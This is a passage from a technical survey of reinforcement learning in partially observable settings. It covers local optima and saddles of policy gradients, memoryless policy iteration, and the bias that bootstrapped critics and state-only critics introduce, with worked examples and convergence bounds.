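| First player: A | 2 | −10 |
| First player: B | −10 | 6 |

A single agent that makes two choices in a row, knows which step it is on and forgets its first choice faces the same problem. Suppose it chooses A with probability 0.9 at both steps. At the second step, B is worse than A by 12 if the first choice was A and better by 16 if it was B. The gradient averages these with the current probabilities:

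$$0.1 \times 16 - 0.9 \times 12 = -9.2.$$

The agent therefore chooses A more often at the second step and, by symmetry, at the first. It converges to a return of 2, where any small change to its policy lowers the return. If it could remember its first choice, it would learn to follow B with B, however rarely it chose B first, and would then learn to start with B, for a return of 6.

Gradient ascent converges to a return of 2 if the probability of A starts above 4/7 at both steps, and to 6 if it starts below 4/7 at both. To make the better outcome more likely, Sinha and colleagues give high returns extra weight by maximizing $\frac1\lambda\log\mathbb{E}[e^{\lambda X}]$, where $X$ is the return. They gradually reduce $\lambda$ to zero to recover the ordinary objective. In the game, when both probabilities of A start at 0.9, updating one player at a time then leads to 6 if $\lambda$ starts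 above about 0.55. The method still guarantees only a local optimum.

### A memory that the policy ignores

Giving the agent enough memory does not remove bad stationary points. In the switching problem, the agent might have a memory with two values, 1 and 2. The memory update may depend on the last action, and the policy may use a different probability of A for each memory value. The agent does best by recording its last action and doing the opposite, which earns 10.

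Now suppose that the agent draws its memory by a fair coin flip at every step and chooses A with probability $19/36$ whatever the memory. Every derivative of the return is then zero. Changing the memory update has no effect because the policy treats both memory values alike. Changing the policy affects the return only through the average probability of A, and the memoryless return peaks when that probability is $19/36$.

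The return at this stationary point is $1/36$. It is not a local maximum, as we can see by changing the memory and the policy together. Let the memory take value 1 with probability $\frac12+\varepsilon$ after A and $\frac12-\varepsilon$ after B. Let the probability of A be $\frac{19}{36}-\delta$ when the memory is 1 and $\frac{19}{36}+\delta$ when it is 2. Averaging over the memory gives

$$P(\text{A after A}) = \frac{19}{36} - 2\varepsilon\delta, \qquad P(\text{A after B}) = \frac{19}{36} + 2\varepsilon\delta.$$

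The advantages of switching and the discounted visits are the same as at the memoryless peak, so for small changes the return is

$$J \approx \frac{1}{36} + 2\varepsilon\delta\,(4.75 \times 2.1 + 5.25 \times 1.9) = \frac{1}{36} + 39.9\,\varepsilon\delta.$$

The return rises if $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ have the same sign and falls if they have opposite signs, so the point is a saddle. The exact return is 0.43 at $\varepsilon = \delta = 0.1$ and $-0.37$ at $\varepsilon = 0.1$, $\delta = -0.1$.

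Exact gradient ascent reaches this saddle if all softmax parameters start at zero, which is a natural initialization. The memory is then a fair coin, and both probabilities of A are 1/2. The gradient for the memory is zero, and the gradients for the two action probabilities are equal, so they rise together to $19/36$ and stop. Sampling noise helps because gradient estimates from sampled episodes are almost never exactly symmetric between the two memory values. Once $\varepsilon$ and $\delta$ differ from zero, ascent amplifies the difference.

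Aberdeen and Baxter note that one step of ascent may leave the region where, by their theorem, the memory's gradient is zero. They also report slightly stricter conditions under which the agent never learns to use its memory. When their model-based algorithm failed on the Heaven/Hell signpost problem with every memory transition allowed, the gradients it computed were zero to within the computer's precision, so sampling noise did not cause the failure.

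Requiring longer memory makes these regions flatter. For the one-bit memory that must hold a signal for ten steps, with expected reward $(2q-1)^{10}$, the derivative at $q = 0.6$ is about 0.00001. At $q = 0.5$ the first nine derivatives are all zero, so the gradient stays close to zero after a small random disturbance.

### Clocks and coin flips

A designer who cannot add memory can still choose between kinds of policy. In an MDP, some fixed deterministic policy is as good as any other. Sinha and Mahajan show that this fails when the agent state is not an information state. The switching problem shows how large the differences can be:

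| Policy without memory of past actions | Best return |
|---|---|
| Deterministic, the same at every step | −8 |
| Random, with the same probabilities at every step | 1/36 |
| Deterministic, different at different steps | 10 |

The last policy chooses A at odd steps and B at even steps. It needs a clock but no record of what it did.

Sinha and Mahajan's own example of the value of a clock is a row of numbered cells. The correct action earns $+1$ and moves the agent one cell to the right, and the wrong one costs 1 and sends it back to the first cell. Action 0 is correct in cells 2, 4, 7, 11 and so on, with the gaps growing by one each time, and action 1 is correct everywhere else. The agent sees only which of two colours its cell has. The best fixed deterministic policy makes two correct choices, then a wrong one, and repeats this forever. Its return is

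$$\frac{1+\gamma-\gamma^2}{1-\gamma^3},$$

or 4.02 at $\gamma = 0.9$. A policy that follows the correct sequence by the clock earns 10. According to their simulations, randomness hardly helps a fixed policy in this problem.

If a policy may differ from step to step, some deterministic policy does at least as well as any random one. Each trajectory's probability has one factor for the action chosen at each step, so the return is linear in one step's action probabilities when the other steps stay fixed. A linear function of these probabilities reaches its maximum at an extreme, where the choice is deterministic. A fixed policy uses the same probabilities at every step, which makes the return nonlinear in them, so its maximum can lie between the extremes, as at $19/36$.

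Sinha and Mahajan prove the result for tasks that never end by taking the viewpoint of a designer who picks the rule for each step in advance. The designer's state is the joint probability distribution of hidden state and agent state, $\xi_t(s,z)$. Together, $\xi_t$ and the rule for step $t$ determine $\xi_{t+1}$ exactly, so dynamic programming can find the best sequence of rules. This requires a model of the environment, and Sinha and colleagues warn that such a dynamic program grows exponentially for teams of agents.

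The theorem for ASMPG allows separate parameters at each step of an episode, so it covers policies that depend on the time step. The number of parameters then grows in proportion to the length of the episode.

### How hard the best memoryless policy is to find

No refinement of gradient ascent is likely to find the best memoryless policy quickly in every POMDP, because the problem is NP-hard. Van Zuijlen and Antunes (2025) note this in *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs*, citing work from 1994 and 2012. A polynomial-time algorithm for it would also give polynomial-time solutions to every problem in NP, including thousands of scheduling and routing problems for which none is known. MDPs with a known model, by contrast, can be solved in polynomial time.

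Trying every policy is possible only in tiny problems. With 2 actions, 4 observations and 6 steps, there are $2^{24}$, or about 17 million, deterministic policies that choose an action from the current observation and the time step. With 10 actions, 20 observations and 20 steps, there are $10^{400}$.

NP-hardness concerns the worst case, so it does not rule out methods that do well on most problems or guarantees that rely on special structure.

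### Improving one step at a time

Van Zuijlen and Antunes adapt policy iteration, a standard method for MDPs that alternates between evaluating a policy and switching to better actions. In an MDP, the agent can improve its choices at all steps at once. Without a Markov state it can't, because a change at one step alters which hidden states lie behind the observations at later steps. Their algorithm therefore changes one step at a time:

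1. Using a model of the POMDP, calculate the probability of each hidden state given the current observation at step $t$, and the value of each action in each hidden state.
2. Average the values with these probabilities, and choose the best action for each observation.
3. Move to a neighbouring step and repeat, sweeping forward through the episode and then back, until nothing changes.

The back-and-forth order saves work because, after a change at step $t$, the algorithm needs to update only the hidden-state probabilities at step $t+1$ when moving forward, or the action values at step $t-1$ when moving back. In a 20-step episode, sweeping in one direction and then jumping back to the start takes 1.9 times as much work per change.

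The return never falls, and the algorithm stops at a policy that no change at a single step can improve. In the switching problem, one forward sweep turns "always A" into perfect alternation. In the two-choice game, the algorithm gets stuck at A, A with a return of 2, because changing either choice alone gives $-10$.

Experiments on randomly generated POMDPs compared policy iteration with gradient ascent, giving both methods the model. With 200 hidden states, 50 observations, 50 actions and 20 steps, both reached the same local optimum, but policy iteration took 0.7 seconds and gradient ascent took 516 seconds, about 740 times as long. In the problem with 17 million policies, both methods found the best one.

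This is good evidence about speed but weaker evidence about the quality of local optima. In nine further problems, the two methods' final returns differed by at most 0.0001, which suggests that randomly generated POMDPs have few poor local optima. Tasks that require the agent to coordinate several choices, like the two-choice game, may have many more.

Most of the speed also depends on knowing the hidden state or having a model. An agent that learns from observations alone must collect new data after every single-step change. In a 10-step problem with 5,000 episodes per change, such an agent needed about ten rounds, or 50,000 episodes, to approach the performance of the version that saw hidden states during training. REINFORCE performed comparably to the observation-only agent, though its policy was stochastic.

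### Linear systems with too few sensors

Control engineers often tune a linear controller by adjusting its gains, the numbers that multiply its measurements. When the controller measures the full state of a linear system and the cost is quadratic, Cen and Chi report a form of gradient domination:

$$\text{cost}(K) - \text{cost}(K^*) \le c\,\|\nabla\,\text{cost}(K)\|^2.$$

Here $K$ contains the gains, $K^*$ contains the best gains, and $c$ is a constant that depends on the system. Gradient descent from any stabilizing gains converges to the best ones even though the cost is not convex, and the error shrinks by at least a fixed factor at each step.

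With fewer sensors, the stabilizing gains may form separate regions. Take a system with position $x$ and control $u$ that obeys $x''' = 2x + u$, where primes denote time derivatives. Its one sensor measures the combination $y = 3x + x' + x''$, and the controller applies $u = -ky$. The closed loop follows

$$x''' + k\,x'' + k\,x' + (3k-2)\,x = 0.$$

By the Routh–Hurwitz stability test, this system is stable when $k$ and $3k-2$ are positive and $k^2 > 3k-2$. This holds for $k$ between 2/3 and 1 and for $k$ above 2, but not for $k$ from 1 to 2.

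Suppose the system starts with $x'' = 1$ and $x = x' = 0$, and the cost is the integral of $x^2 + u^2$. The lowest cost is 22.6 in the first region, at $k \approx 0.80$, and 3.5 in the second, at $k \approx 4.15$. The cost becomes infinite at the edges of both regions, so gradient descent with small steps from $k = 0.8$ cannot reach the second region.

If the controller could measure $x$, $x'$ and $x''$ separately, it could set three gains, and the stabilizing combinations would form one connected region. The single sensor restricts the gains to a line that leaves this region and re-enters it.

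Adding memory to the controller can create saddles like the one in the switching problem. Consider $x_{t+1} = 0.9x_t + u_t + w_t$ with a noisy sensor $y_t = x_t + v_t$, where both noises are independent with variance 1. The controller applies $u_t = c\,z_t$ using a memory $z_{t+1} = \lambda z_t + b\,y_t$, where $\lambda$ is now a memory gain. If $b = c = 0$, the measurements do not affect the memory and the memory does not affect the control, so the gradient is zero. The average of $x^2$ is 5.26 there, but it falls to 2.30 with $\lambda = 0$, $b = 1$ and $c = -0.3$.

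These difficulties come from searching over the gains directly. If the model is known, an engineer can separately calculate the Kalman filter and the best gains to apply to its estimate, and the resulting controller is optimal for quadratic costs and Gaussian noise.

### Conditions that restore global convergence

One way to recover a global guarantee is to let the policy use the whole history, which always has the Markov property. *A Policy Gradient Method for Confounded POMDPs* (Hong, Qi and Xu, 2024) does this for an agent that learns only from records. A POMDP is *confounded* when whoever chose the recorded actions used information that the records omit. For example, if doctors gave a strong drug mainly to patients who looked very ill, and nobody recorded how ill they looked, the drug may appear harmful when it helps.

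Hong and colleagues correct for this using an observation from before the first decision. They solve a series of equations for *bridge functions*, working back from the last step. These functions depend only on recorded variables, but their averages give the correct return and gradient for a new policy. The policy has separate parameters for each step and may use all earlier observations and actions.

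Suppose the agent takes $K$ gradient steps using $N$ recorded episodes of length $T$, and the policy has $d$ parameters. If $K$ grows in proportion to $N$, the gap to the best policy is at most of order

$$\left(1+\frac1\mu\right)\frac{\sqrt d\;T^{4.5}}{\sqrt K} + \frac{\text{constant}}{\sqrt N} + \varepsilon_{\text{approx}}.$$

The last term measures how far the chosen family of policies falls short of what is needed to find the best policy. More data or more steps do not reduce it.

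The guarantee requires records that cover every situation any candidate policy could reach, and an early observation that carries enough information about the hidden state. It also requires $\mu$ to be positive for every candidate policy. This number is a lower bound on how strongly each direction in the parameter space affects the action probabilities, averaged over the histories that the policy reaches.

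This last condition is hard to meet with a complete table of histories. The switching problem has $2^9 = 512$ possible action sequences before step 10. Even if the agent reaches all of them equally often and chooses A half the time, a parameter for one of them gives $\mu = \frac14 \times \frac{1}{512}$, so the factor $1 + 1/\mu$ is 2,049. This factor roughly doubles with each further step. A compact policy can avoid this growth, but then $\varepsilon_{\text{approx}}$ may be large.

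In a small simulation with 10,000 recorded episodes, Hong and colleagues' method came close to the best policy in its class within 60 gradient steps. A version that treated the observation as the state did not, because the missing information biased its gradient at every step.

Kar and colleagues leave to future work the search for conditions that guarantee the best policy in general non-Markovian decision processes with a learned memory.

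## Critics that learn from an incomplete state

Most practical policy gradient algorithms, including PPO, train on a critic's estimates instead of complete observed returns. This reduces noise but can bias the gradient estimate when the state is not Markov. Learning may then settle where the estimated gradient is zero but the true gradient is not.

### Observed returns and bootstrapped targets

An example in *An Analysis of non-Markov Automata Games* (Pendrith and McGarity, 1997) shows where the bias comes from. An episode starts in location A or B with equal probability. From A the agent can stop or continue to C, and from B it always moves to C. The episode ends after C, with a reward of 1 if it started in A and 0 if it started in B. The agent sees only its current location, so C looks the same whether the episode started in A or B.

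With a discount factor of 0.9, continuing from A is worth 0.9, because it always leads to a reward of 1 a step later. Averaging observed returns gives exactly this value. A bootstrapped target replaces that reward with the critic's value for C. If the agent always continues, half of its visits to C come from each start, so the value of C is 0.5 and continuing from A appears to be worth 0.45. If the reward for stopping is 0.6, the agent learns to stop at A. Visits to C then come mostly from B, so the value of C falls towards 0 and the estimated value of continuing from A falls with it.

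More data would not help, because the critic converges to the solution of the wrong equation. Allen, Kirtland and colleagues (2024), in *Mitigating Partial Observability in Sequential Decision Processes via the Lambda Discrepancy*, show that one-step bootstrapping finds the correct values for an *effective MDP*, in which the behaviour of each observation is an average over the hidden states behind it. For a memoryless policy, let $P(s \mid y)$ be the share of visits to observation $y$ that come from hidden state $s$. The bootstrapped values $V_0$ and the averages of observed returns $V_1$ are

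$$V_0(y) = \sum_s P(s \mid y)\,\mathbb{E}\left[R + \gamma V_0(Y') \mid s\right], \qquad V_1(y) = \sum_s P(s \mid y)\,V(s).$$

$V_1$ averages the true values of the hidden states. $V_0$ averages again at every step, which erases the difference between arriving in C from A and arriving from B.

Many algorithms mix the two, using a parameter $\lambda$ between 0 and 1. A target that adds up $n$ observed rewards before bootstrapping gets weight $(1-\lambda)\lambda^{n-1}$, so $\lambda = 0$ means one-step bootstrapping and $\lambda = 1$ means the full observed return. In the example, the estimated value of continuing from A is $0.9\,(\lambda + 0.5(1-\lambda))$, or 0.855 at $\lambda = 0.9$. The estimate is below the true value of 0.9 for every $\lambda$ below 1, so if the reward for stopping is between the two, the agent stops when it should continue.

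Allen and colleagues test for aliasing by training two critics with different values of $\lambda$ and measuring the difference between their value estimates. The difference is zero in every MDP and almost always nonzero in a broad class of POMDPs. In the T-maze, a policy that always goes up at the junction reaches the goal after one starting signal and never after the other, so observed returns give the two signals different values. One-step bootstrapping gives them the same value because the corridor looks the same after either signal.

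### Leaving the best policy

Bootstrapping can also drive an agent away from the best policy after it has found it. Another of Pendrith and McGarity's examples resembles the earlier two-choice game, in which the agent forgets its first choice before it makes the second. The reward comes at the end:

| | Second choice: 0 | Second choice: 1 |
|---|---|---|
| First choice: 0 | 1 | −2 |
| First choice: 1 | 0 | 2 |

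The best policy chooses 1 both times. But one-step Q-learning values each first choice by the observation that follows, which is the same after either. The two first choices therefore have equal values, and exploration makes them about equally common. On average, the second choice then earns 0.5 for action 0 and 0 for action 1, so the agent switches to action 0.

This cannot happen with complete, undiscounted returns. Pendrith and McGarity prove that the best policy based on observations is then an equilibrium, meaning that no change of action at a single observation looks better. This holds because such a change alters the total return by the probability of reaching the observation times the change in the average return from there. Worse policies, such as choosing 0 both times, can also be equilibria.

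With discounting, even complete returns can make the worse action look better. Suppose the agent reaches location D after one step in half of its episodes and after two steps in the rest. At D, action 0 gives a reward of 1 after the short route and 1.05 after the long one, while action 1 gives 2 after the short route and 0 after the long one. Action 0 looks better at D, with an average of 1.025 against 1. But when rewards are discounted from the start of the episode with a factor of 0.9, action 1 is better, with an average of 0.9 against 0.875, because rewards after the long route count for less. The factor $\gamma^{t-1}$ in the policy gradient formula corrects for this, if the algorithm keeps it.

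### A linear system with a hidden driver

These examples show that the bias exists, but not how large it is in a control problem. Gözel (2026), in *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability*, calculates it exactly for one linear system. The controller observes $v$ every 0.05 time units and sets $u$. It never observes $z$, which pushes $v$ much as the wind pushed the drone:

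$$\frac{dv}{dt} = z + u, \qquad \frac{dz}{dt} = -z - 0.3v + \text{noise}.$$

The cost per unit of time is $v^2 + u^2$. A controller with a Kalman filter achieves the lowest possible average cost, 0.1989. The best memoryless controller, $u = -kv$ with $k = 1.649$, has an average cost of 0.2196, only 10.4% more. Memory therefore reduces the cost only slightly here, and a learner that found this gain would do well.

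Gözel's learner adds random exploration with variance 0.09 to $u$ and uses one-step bootstrapping. Its critic estimates future cost as a quadratic function of $v$. The true future cost is also quadratic, so any error comes from the missing variable. The coefficient of $v^2$, which Gözel calls the curvature, converges to

$$\theta = \frac{0.05\,(1+k^2)}{1-\beta c^2},$$

where $\beta = 0.9975$ is the discount factor per step and $c$ is the correlation between successive readings of $v$.

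At the best gain, the controller alone would shrink $v$ by 8% per step. But when $v$ is large, $z$ has usually been pushing it up and still is. The two effects nearly cancel over one step, so $c$ is 0.996. The formula for $\theta$ extrapolates from this single step, assuming that the expected deviation of $v^2$ from its average shrinks by a factor of $c^2$ every step. At that rate the deviation would take 80 steps to halve, but it actually halves within 15 because $z$ fades. The critic has no term for $z$, so the apparent persistence shows up in the curvature, which is 16.7.

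Gözel compares this with a true curvature of 1.11, calculated with $z$ held fixed. Because a large $v$ usually comes with a large $z$, the expected future cost given $v$ alone rises more steeply. In this system, a critic trained on full returns would converge to a curvature of 3.1. Bootstrapping therefore inflates the curvature about fivefold relative to 3.1, rather than the fifteenfold found relative to 1.11.

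The inflated curvature makes strong control look too attractive. A higher gain costs more effort, in proportion to $k$, and lowers the next $v^2$, which the critic prices at $\theta$. The expected update is zero only where the two balance:

$$k \approx \beta c\,\theta.$$

At $k = 1.649$ the right-hand side is 16.6, so the learner raises the gain. The balance is at a gain of 24.79, where the cost is 0.2964. This is 35% higher than the cost of the best memoryless controller and 49% higher than the cost of the controller with the Kalman filter. When Gözel's critic also receives $z$, the expected update is zero at $k = 1.649$.

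At such a high gain, the controller cancels $z$ almost completely and keeps $v$ near zero, so nearly all of the cost comes from the effort of cancelling. Gözel proves that as sampling gets faster, the cost at any gain proportional to the sampling rate approaches the variance of the disturbance, which is 0.3 here. This holds for a broad class of disturbances that $v$ does not influence, whatever their distribution. The gain, however, depends on the distribution, and it ranged from 8.75 to 29.88 for five disturbances with the same correlations over time.

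All these results concern the *expected* update after the critic has converged. Gözel does not prove that a learner reaches the gain of 24.79. Six test runs that started at the best gain all drifted away from it, but after 1.2 million steps they had reached only 4.82, while the averaged equations predicted 6.02. At a gain of 4.82, the cost is about 14% above that of the best memoryless controller.

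### How far to look before bootstrapping

Raising $\lambda$ removes almost all of the excess cost only when $\lambda$ is close to 1. The look-ahead in the table is the average time for which the target uses observed costs before it relies on the critic.

| $\lambda$ | Look-ahead, in time units | Cost where the expected update is zero | Excess over the best memoryless controller |
|---|---|---|---|
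| 0 | 0.05 | 0.2964 | 35% |
| 0.9 | 0.49 | 0.2921 | 33% |
| 0.984 | 2.7 | 0.2699 | 23% |
| 0.99 | 4.0 | 0.2229 | 1.5% |
| 0.999 | 14 | 0.2198 | 0.1% |

At $\lambda = 0.95$, a common default in PPO, the expected update is zero at a gain of 17.7, still more than ten times the best gain. The improvement comes when the look-ahead exceeds the hidden driver's memory of about one time unit. Across nine combinations of memory and sampling interval, the excess had halved once the look-ahead was 1.9 to 3.4 times the memory.

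Therefore, no single value of $\lambda$ is safe for every system. At $\lambda = 0.97$ the excess is 29.6% in this system, but 3.9% if the hidden driver fades twice as fast. Sampling twice as often also roughly halves the look-ahead at a given $\lambda$, so a setting that worked may stop working. However, a longer look-ahead makes the gradient estimate noisier.

Gözel then trained neural networks on the same system with PPO, using five runs of ten million steps for each setting. Some agents received only the current $v$, and others received the last 32 readings, which span 1.6 time units. The table gives median costs.

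| $\lambda$ | Predicted cost | PPO with the current reading | PPO with 32 readings |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2921 | 0.3175 | 0.3165 |
| 0.99 | 0.2229 | 0.2338 | 0.2265 |

Changing $\lambda$ made a large difference and adding readings made almost none. No run did better than the best memoryless controller, although 32 readings contain useful information about $z$.

The evidence about $\lambda$ is stronger than the evidence about memory. In an earlier program of Gözel's, agents with 32 readings did reach the best memoryless cost at $\lambda = 0.9$, and Gözel has not identified which difference between the programs explains the discrepancy. The stacked input also left out past actions, which would have helped to distinguish $z$'s push from the controller's. Gözel did not test recurrent networks.

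Gözel predicted that the agents with 32 readings would keep a low cost at $\lambda = 0.9$ if their exploration noise stayed constant instead of shrinking during training. All five runs failed, with costs between 0.344 and 0.360. In three of them the gain rose and then collapsed towards zero, which the theory does not explain. With the same constant noise and $\lambda = 0.99$, four of five runs stayed near the best memoryless cost.

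### Critics that see the hidden state

When a simulator exposes the hidden state during training, an obvious design is to give the critic that state instead of the history. Baisero and Amato (2021) show in *Unbiased Asymmetric Reinforcement Learning under Partial Observability* that this introduces its own bias.

The hidden state determines how the environment will behave, but not what the agent will do, which depends on what it remembers. Suppose an agent at a junction receives $+1$ for turning the right way and $-1$ for turning the wrong way. If it has read a signpost, it turns correctly, so its expected reward is 1. Otherwise it guesses, and its expected reward is 0. The hidden state, which is the agent's position and the goal's location, is the same in both cases. If the agent has read the signpost on half of its visits, a critic given only this state values the junction at 0.5 either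 way, so reading the signpost gets no credit.

Baisero and Amato's general proof uses two histories that lead to the same belief about the hidden state but to different actions. The histories have different true values, but averaging a state-only critic over the belief gives both the same value. They also show that when the policy uses memory, a state generally has no fixed value, because the mix of histories that lead to it changes over time.

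Their correction is to give the critic both the history $h$ and the hidden state $s$. Averaging its values over the hidden state gives the value of the history,

$$V^\pi(h) = \mathbb{E}\left[V^\pi(h,S) \mid h\right],$$

and the same is true of action values, so the policy gradient stays correct.

Baisero and Amato compared the critics on eight navigation tasks that require memory, with 20 runs for each setting. Only the critic with both inputs learned two versions of the Heaven/Hell signpost problem, and it also did best on two shopping tasks. On the other four tasks it matched the better of the two simpler critics. The state-only critic was competitive on one task.

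The history's value already gives the correct gradient, so it is not obvious why the hidden state helps. Baisero and Amato suggest that the state summarizes information that the critic's network would otherwise have to extract from the history.

Ebi, Ernst and colleagues (2025) prove in *Informed Asymmetric Actor-Critic* that the gradient stays correct without the whole hidden state if the critic receives the history and any signal that depends on that state, such as an extra camera or the action that an expert with full information would choose. In their experiments, well-chosen signals matched or outperformed the full state. Their proof requires the full history. If the critic receives only a lossy summary of the history and a partial signal, aliasing can bias the critic again.

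### Bounds for agents with finite memory

*Finite-Time Analysis of Natural Actor-Critic for POMDPs* (Cayci, He and Srikant, 2022) bounds how far a bootstrapping learner can end up from the best policy. The agent has a fixed finite memory and improves its policy with the natural policy gradient. The critic is linear in a set of features and adds up $m$ observed rewards before it bootstraps. Lambrechts and colleagues correct some details of the proof and extend it to a critic that takes the hidden state as an additional input. The table lists the sources of error for $K$ critic updates per policy update, $N$ samples for estimating each policy update, and $T$ policy updates.

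| Source of error | Critic sees the agent state | Critic also sees the hidden state |
|---|---|---|
| Too few critic updates | Shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$ | Shrinks as $K^{-1/4}$ |
| Critic's features cannot fit the true values | Yes | Yes |
| Updates start and end in different mixes of states | Shrinks as $m$ grows | Shrinks as $m$ grows |
| Aliasing in the critic | Shrinks as $m$ grows | None |
| Agent state loses information about the hidden state | Yes | None |
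| Noise in the policy update | Shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$ | Shrinks as $N^{-1/4}$ |
| Policy's features cannot fit the advantages | Yes | Yes, and possibly larger |
| Too few policy updates | Shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$ | Shrinks as $T^{-1/2}$ |

According to Cayci and colleagues, the two errors that depend on $m$ shrink together at least as fast as $\gamma^{m/2}$. Reducing this factor to 0.1 takes $m = 44$ steps at $\gamma = 0.9$ and 459 steps at $\gamma = 0.99$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, $m = 44$, rewards between 0 and 1 and critic weights of length at most 10, the bound on the error from too few critic updates falls to 1 after about 430,000 updates. Reducing it to 0.1 takes 10,000 times as many.

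The theorem compares the learner with the best policy that uses the same agent state. Giving the critic access to the hidden state removes errors from training, but the finished policy must still choose actions from the agent state alone.

It can also make one error larger, because the hidden state affects the advantages and a policy that does not see that state cannot match them. In the switching problem, with rewards rescaled to lie between 0 and 1, returns lie between 0 and 10. Suppose the agent already has the best memoryless policy, so the true gap is zero. With a critic that sees the hidden state, the mismatch in advantages alone contributes about 10 to the bound. With a critic that does not, the information lost by the agent state contributes about 90. The first bound is much smaller, but neither excludes any possible return, so the theorems are more useful for identifying sources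 of error than for predicting performance.

Both theorems assume that the learner can draw independent samples from the discounted visit distribution of its current policy. It can get each sample by restarting the environment and running the policy for a random number of steps, nine on average at $\gamma = 0.9$. A physical plant may not allow so many restarts. The guarantee applies to the best policy found during training, which may not be the last one.

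Another assumption is that every policy during training keeps visiting the situations that the best policy visits. The bound multiplies most of the errors by a *concentrability coefficient*, which measures how much more often the best policy visits some situation than the current policy does. A larger memory loses less information but tends to raise this coefficient, because it creates more situations to visit.

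Cayci and colleagues prove that the information lost by keeping only a window of recent observations and actions shrinks geometrically with the window's length. The proof requires a strong form of filter stability and a best policy that keeps some randomness. In a favourable case the error shrinks by a quarter per step, so a window of 16 steps leaves about 1% of it. But with ten possible observations and four actions, there are about $4 \times 10^{26}$ such windows.

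### Bounds for recurrent networks

*Recurrent Natural Policy Gradient for POMDPs* analyses a critic that reads the entire history through a recurrent network. Bootstrapping is then legitimate, because the full history is always Markov, and the aliasing term disappears. In its place are errors that depend on the network. For $K$ updates, a network with $w$ hidden units and training runs cut off after $T$ steps, the bound on the critic's average squared error has the form

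$$\frac{C_1}{\sqrt K} + \frac{C_2}{\sqrt w} + C_3\,\gamma^T.$$

The constants $C_1$ and $C_2$ depend on how strongly the network carries information from one step to the next. Let $a$ be the largest factor by which one step can multiply a small change in a hidden unit. The constants are polynomials in

$$1 + a + a^2 + \cdots + a^{T-1}.$$

If $a = 0.9$, this sum never exceeds 10, but the effect of an early observation fades quickly. If $a = 1.1$, the sum is about 138,000 at $T = 100$, and the network width and number of updates that the theorem requires increase with it. This growth is the exploding gradient problem known from training recurrent networks.

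Cutting off the runs also weakens the guarantee for the policy, adding $2\gamma^T/(1-\gamma)^2$ to the bound when rewards lie between $-1$ and $1$. At $\gamma = 0.99$, this term falls below 1 only when $T$ reaches 986.

The theorem assumes independent runs from the start, and true values that a very wide network of this type can represent. It also requires the training policies to cover every complete trajectory that the best policy might produce. The coefficient for this coverage is the largest ratio of a trajectory's probability under the best policy to its probability under a training policy. Training starts from a policy that chooses all actions with equal probability. If there are two actions and the best policy is deterministic, the coefficient is at least $2^T$ for runs of $T$ steps, or about a million for 20 steps.

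## Q-learning on a state that is not Markov

A Q-learning agent acts on its estimates of action values, so an error in the estimates changes its behaviour directly. When the agent state $Z_t$ takes the place of a Markov state, the update for the pair just visited is

$$Q_{t+1}(Z_t,A_t) = Q_t(Z_t,A_t) + \alpha_t\left(U_t - Q_t(Z_t,A_t)\right), \qquad U_t = R_t + \gamma\max_{a}Q_t(Z_{t+1},a),$$

where $\alpha_t$ is the step size and $U_t$ is the target. All other estimates stay as they are.

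The convergence theorems below assume that the agent gathers its data with a fixed *exploring policy*, which picks actions at random with probabilities that depend only on the agent state. After learning, the agent switches to the *greedy* policy, which takes the action with the highest estimated value.

### The offset due to history

Chandak and colleagues split the update into three parts. Treating the current estimates as fixed, we can write

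$$U_t - Q_t = \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U_t \mid Z_t,A_t] - Q_t}_{\text{usual term}} + \underbrace{\mathbb{E}[U_t \mid H_t,A_t] - \mathbb{E}[U_t \mid Z_t,A_t]}_{\text{offset}} + \underbrace{U_t - \mathbb{E}[U_t \mid H_t,A_t]}_{\text{noise}}.$$

The usual term and the noise also appear in an MDP. The offset is the difference between the target predicted from the full history and the target predicted from the agent state. If the agent state is an information state, the two predictions are equal, so the offset is always zero.

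In the switching problem, the agent earns $+1$ for changing its action and $-1$ for repeating it. Suppose the exploring policy picks A with probability 0.6. When the agent picks B, its average reward is $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. The reward is $+1$ if the last action was A, an offset of 0.8 from this average, and $-1$ if it was B, an offset of $-1.2$. Over many steps the offsets average to zero, because $0.6 \times 0.8 - 0.4 \times 1.2 = 0$.

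They cancel in general too, since the agent state's prediction is the average of the histories' predictions under the exploring policy. As the step sizes shrink, the estimates barely move while the offsets average out, and only the usual term has a lasting effect. Chandak and colleagues prove that the estimates converge with probability 1 to the unique solution of

$$Q(z,a) = \bar r(z,a) + \gamma\sum_{z'}\bar P(z' \mid z,a)\max_{a'}Q(z',a').$$

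This is the Bellman equation of an artificial MDP. Its rewards $\bar r$ and transition probabilities $\bar P$ are averages over the histories that the exploring policy produces, so a different exploring policy generally gives a different limit.

The theorem requires step sizes, such as $1/t$, whose sum is infinite and whose squares have a finite sum. The agent must keep trying every action in every agent state, the influence of the distant past on the next observation must fade, and the process must settle into a statistically steady pattern. Except when the environment changes slowly, Chandak and colleagues describe learning in environments that never settle as a major open problem.

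Convergence can also take longer than in an MDP, because an offset caused by a slow hidden variable can keep the same sign for many steps, whereas successive noise terms are uncorrelated. If the correlation between offsets $k$ steps apart is $0.98^k$, averaging them out takes about 99 times as many steps as averaging out uncorrelated noise of the same variance. Chandak and colleagues' bound on the error after a finite number of steps has a separate term for the offsets, which they can control only by assuming that dependence on the past is weak enough.

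### What the limit is worth

The artificial MDP for the switching problem has one state. With A explored at probability 0.6, B earns 0.2 per step and A earns $-0.2$. The best plan is to play B forever, so

$$Q(B) = \frac{0.2}{1-0.9} = 2, \qquad Q(A) = -0.2 + 0.9 \times 2 = 1.6.$$

The greedy policy therefore always plays B. In the real problem this earns $-10$, the lowest possible return.

| Probability of A while exploring | $Q(A)$ | $Q(B)$ | Greedy policy | Its actual return |
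|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 2 | 1.6 | Always A | −8 |
| 0.6 | 1.6 | 2 | Always B | −10 |
| 0.9 | 6.4 | 8 | Always B | −10 |

B looks good in the data because it often follows A. Once the agent plays B at every step, B never follows A. The more the exploring policy favours A, the higher the estimate for B and the larger the error. The exploring policy with probability 0.6 earns $-0.16$, so the agent would have done much better to keep exploring than to follow the policy it learned. This cannot happen in an MDP, because Q-learning finds the best policy from any exploring policy that keeps trying every action in every state.

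### Convergence from long-run averages

Proofs that Q-learning converges on non-Markov states go back to the 1994 paper by Singh and colleagues, who used the observation as the state. Kara and Yüksel prove a more general theorem with two conditions on the data:

1. *Ergodicity.* For each agent state and action, the average reward and the frequency of each next agent state settle to fixed values.
2. *Positivity.* The agent visits every combination of agent state and action in a positive share of all steps.

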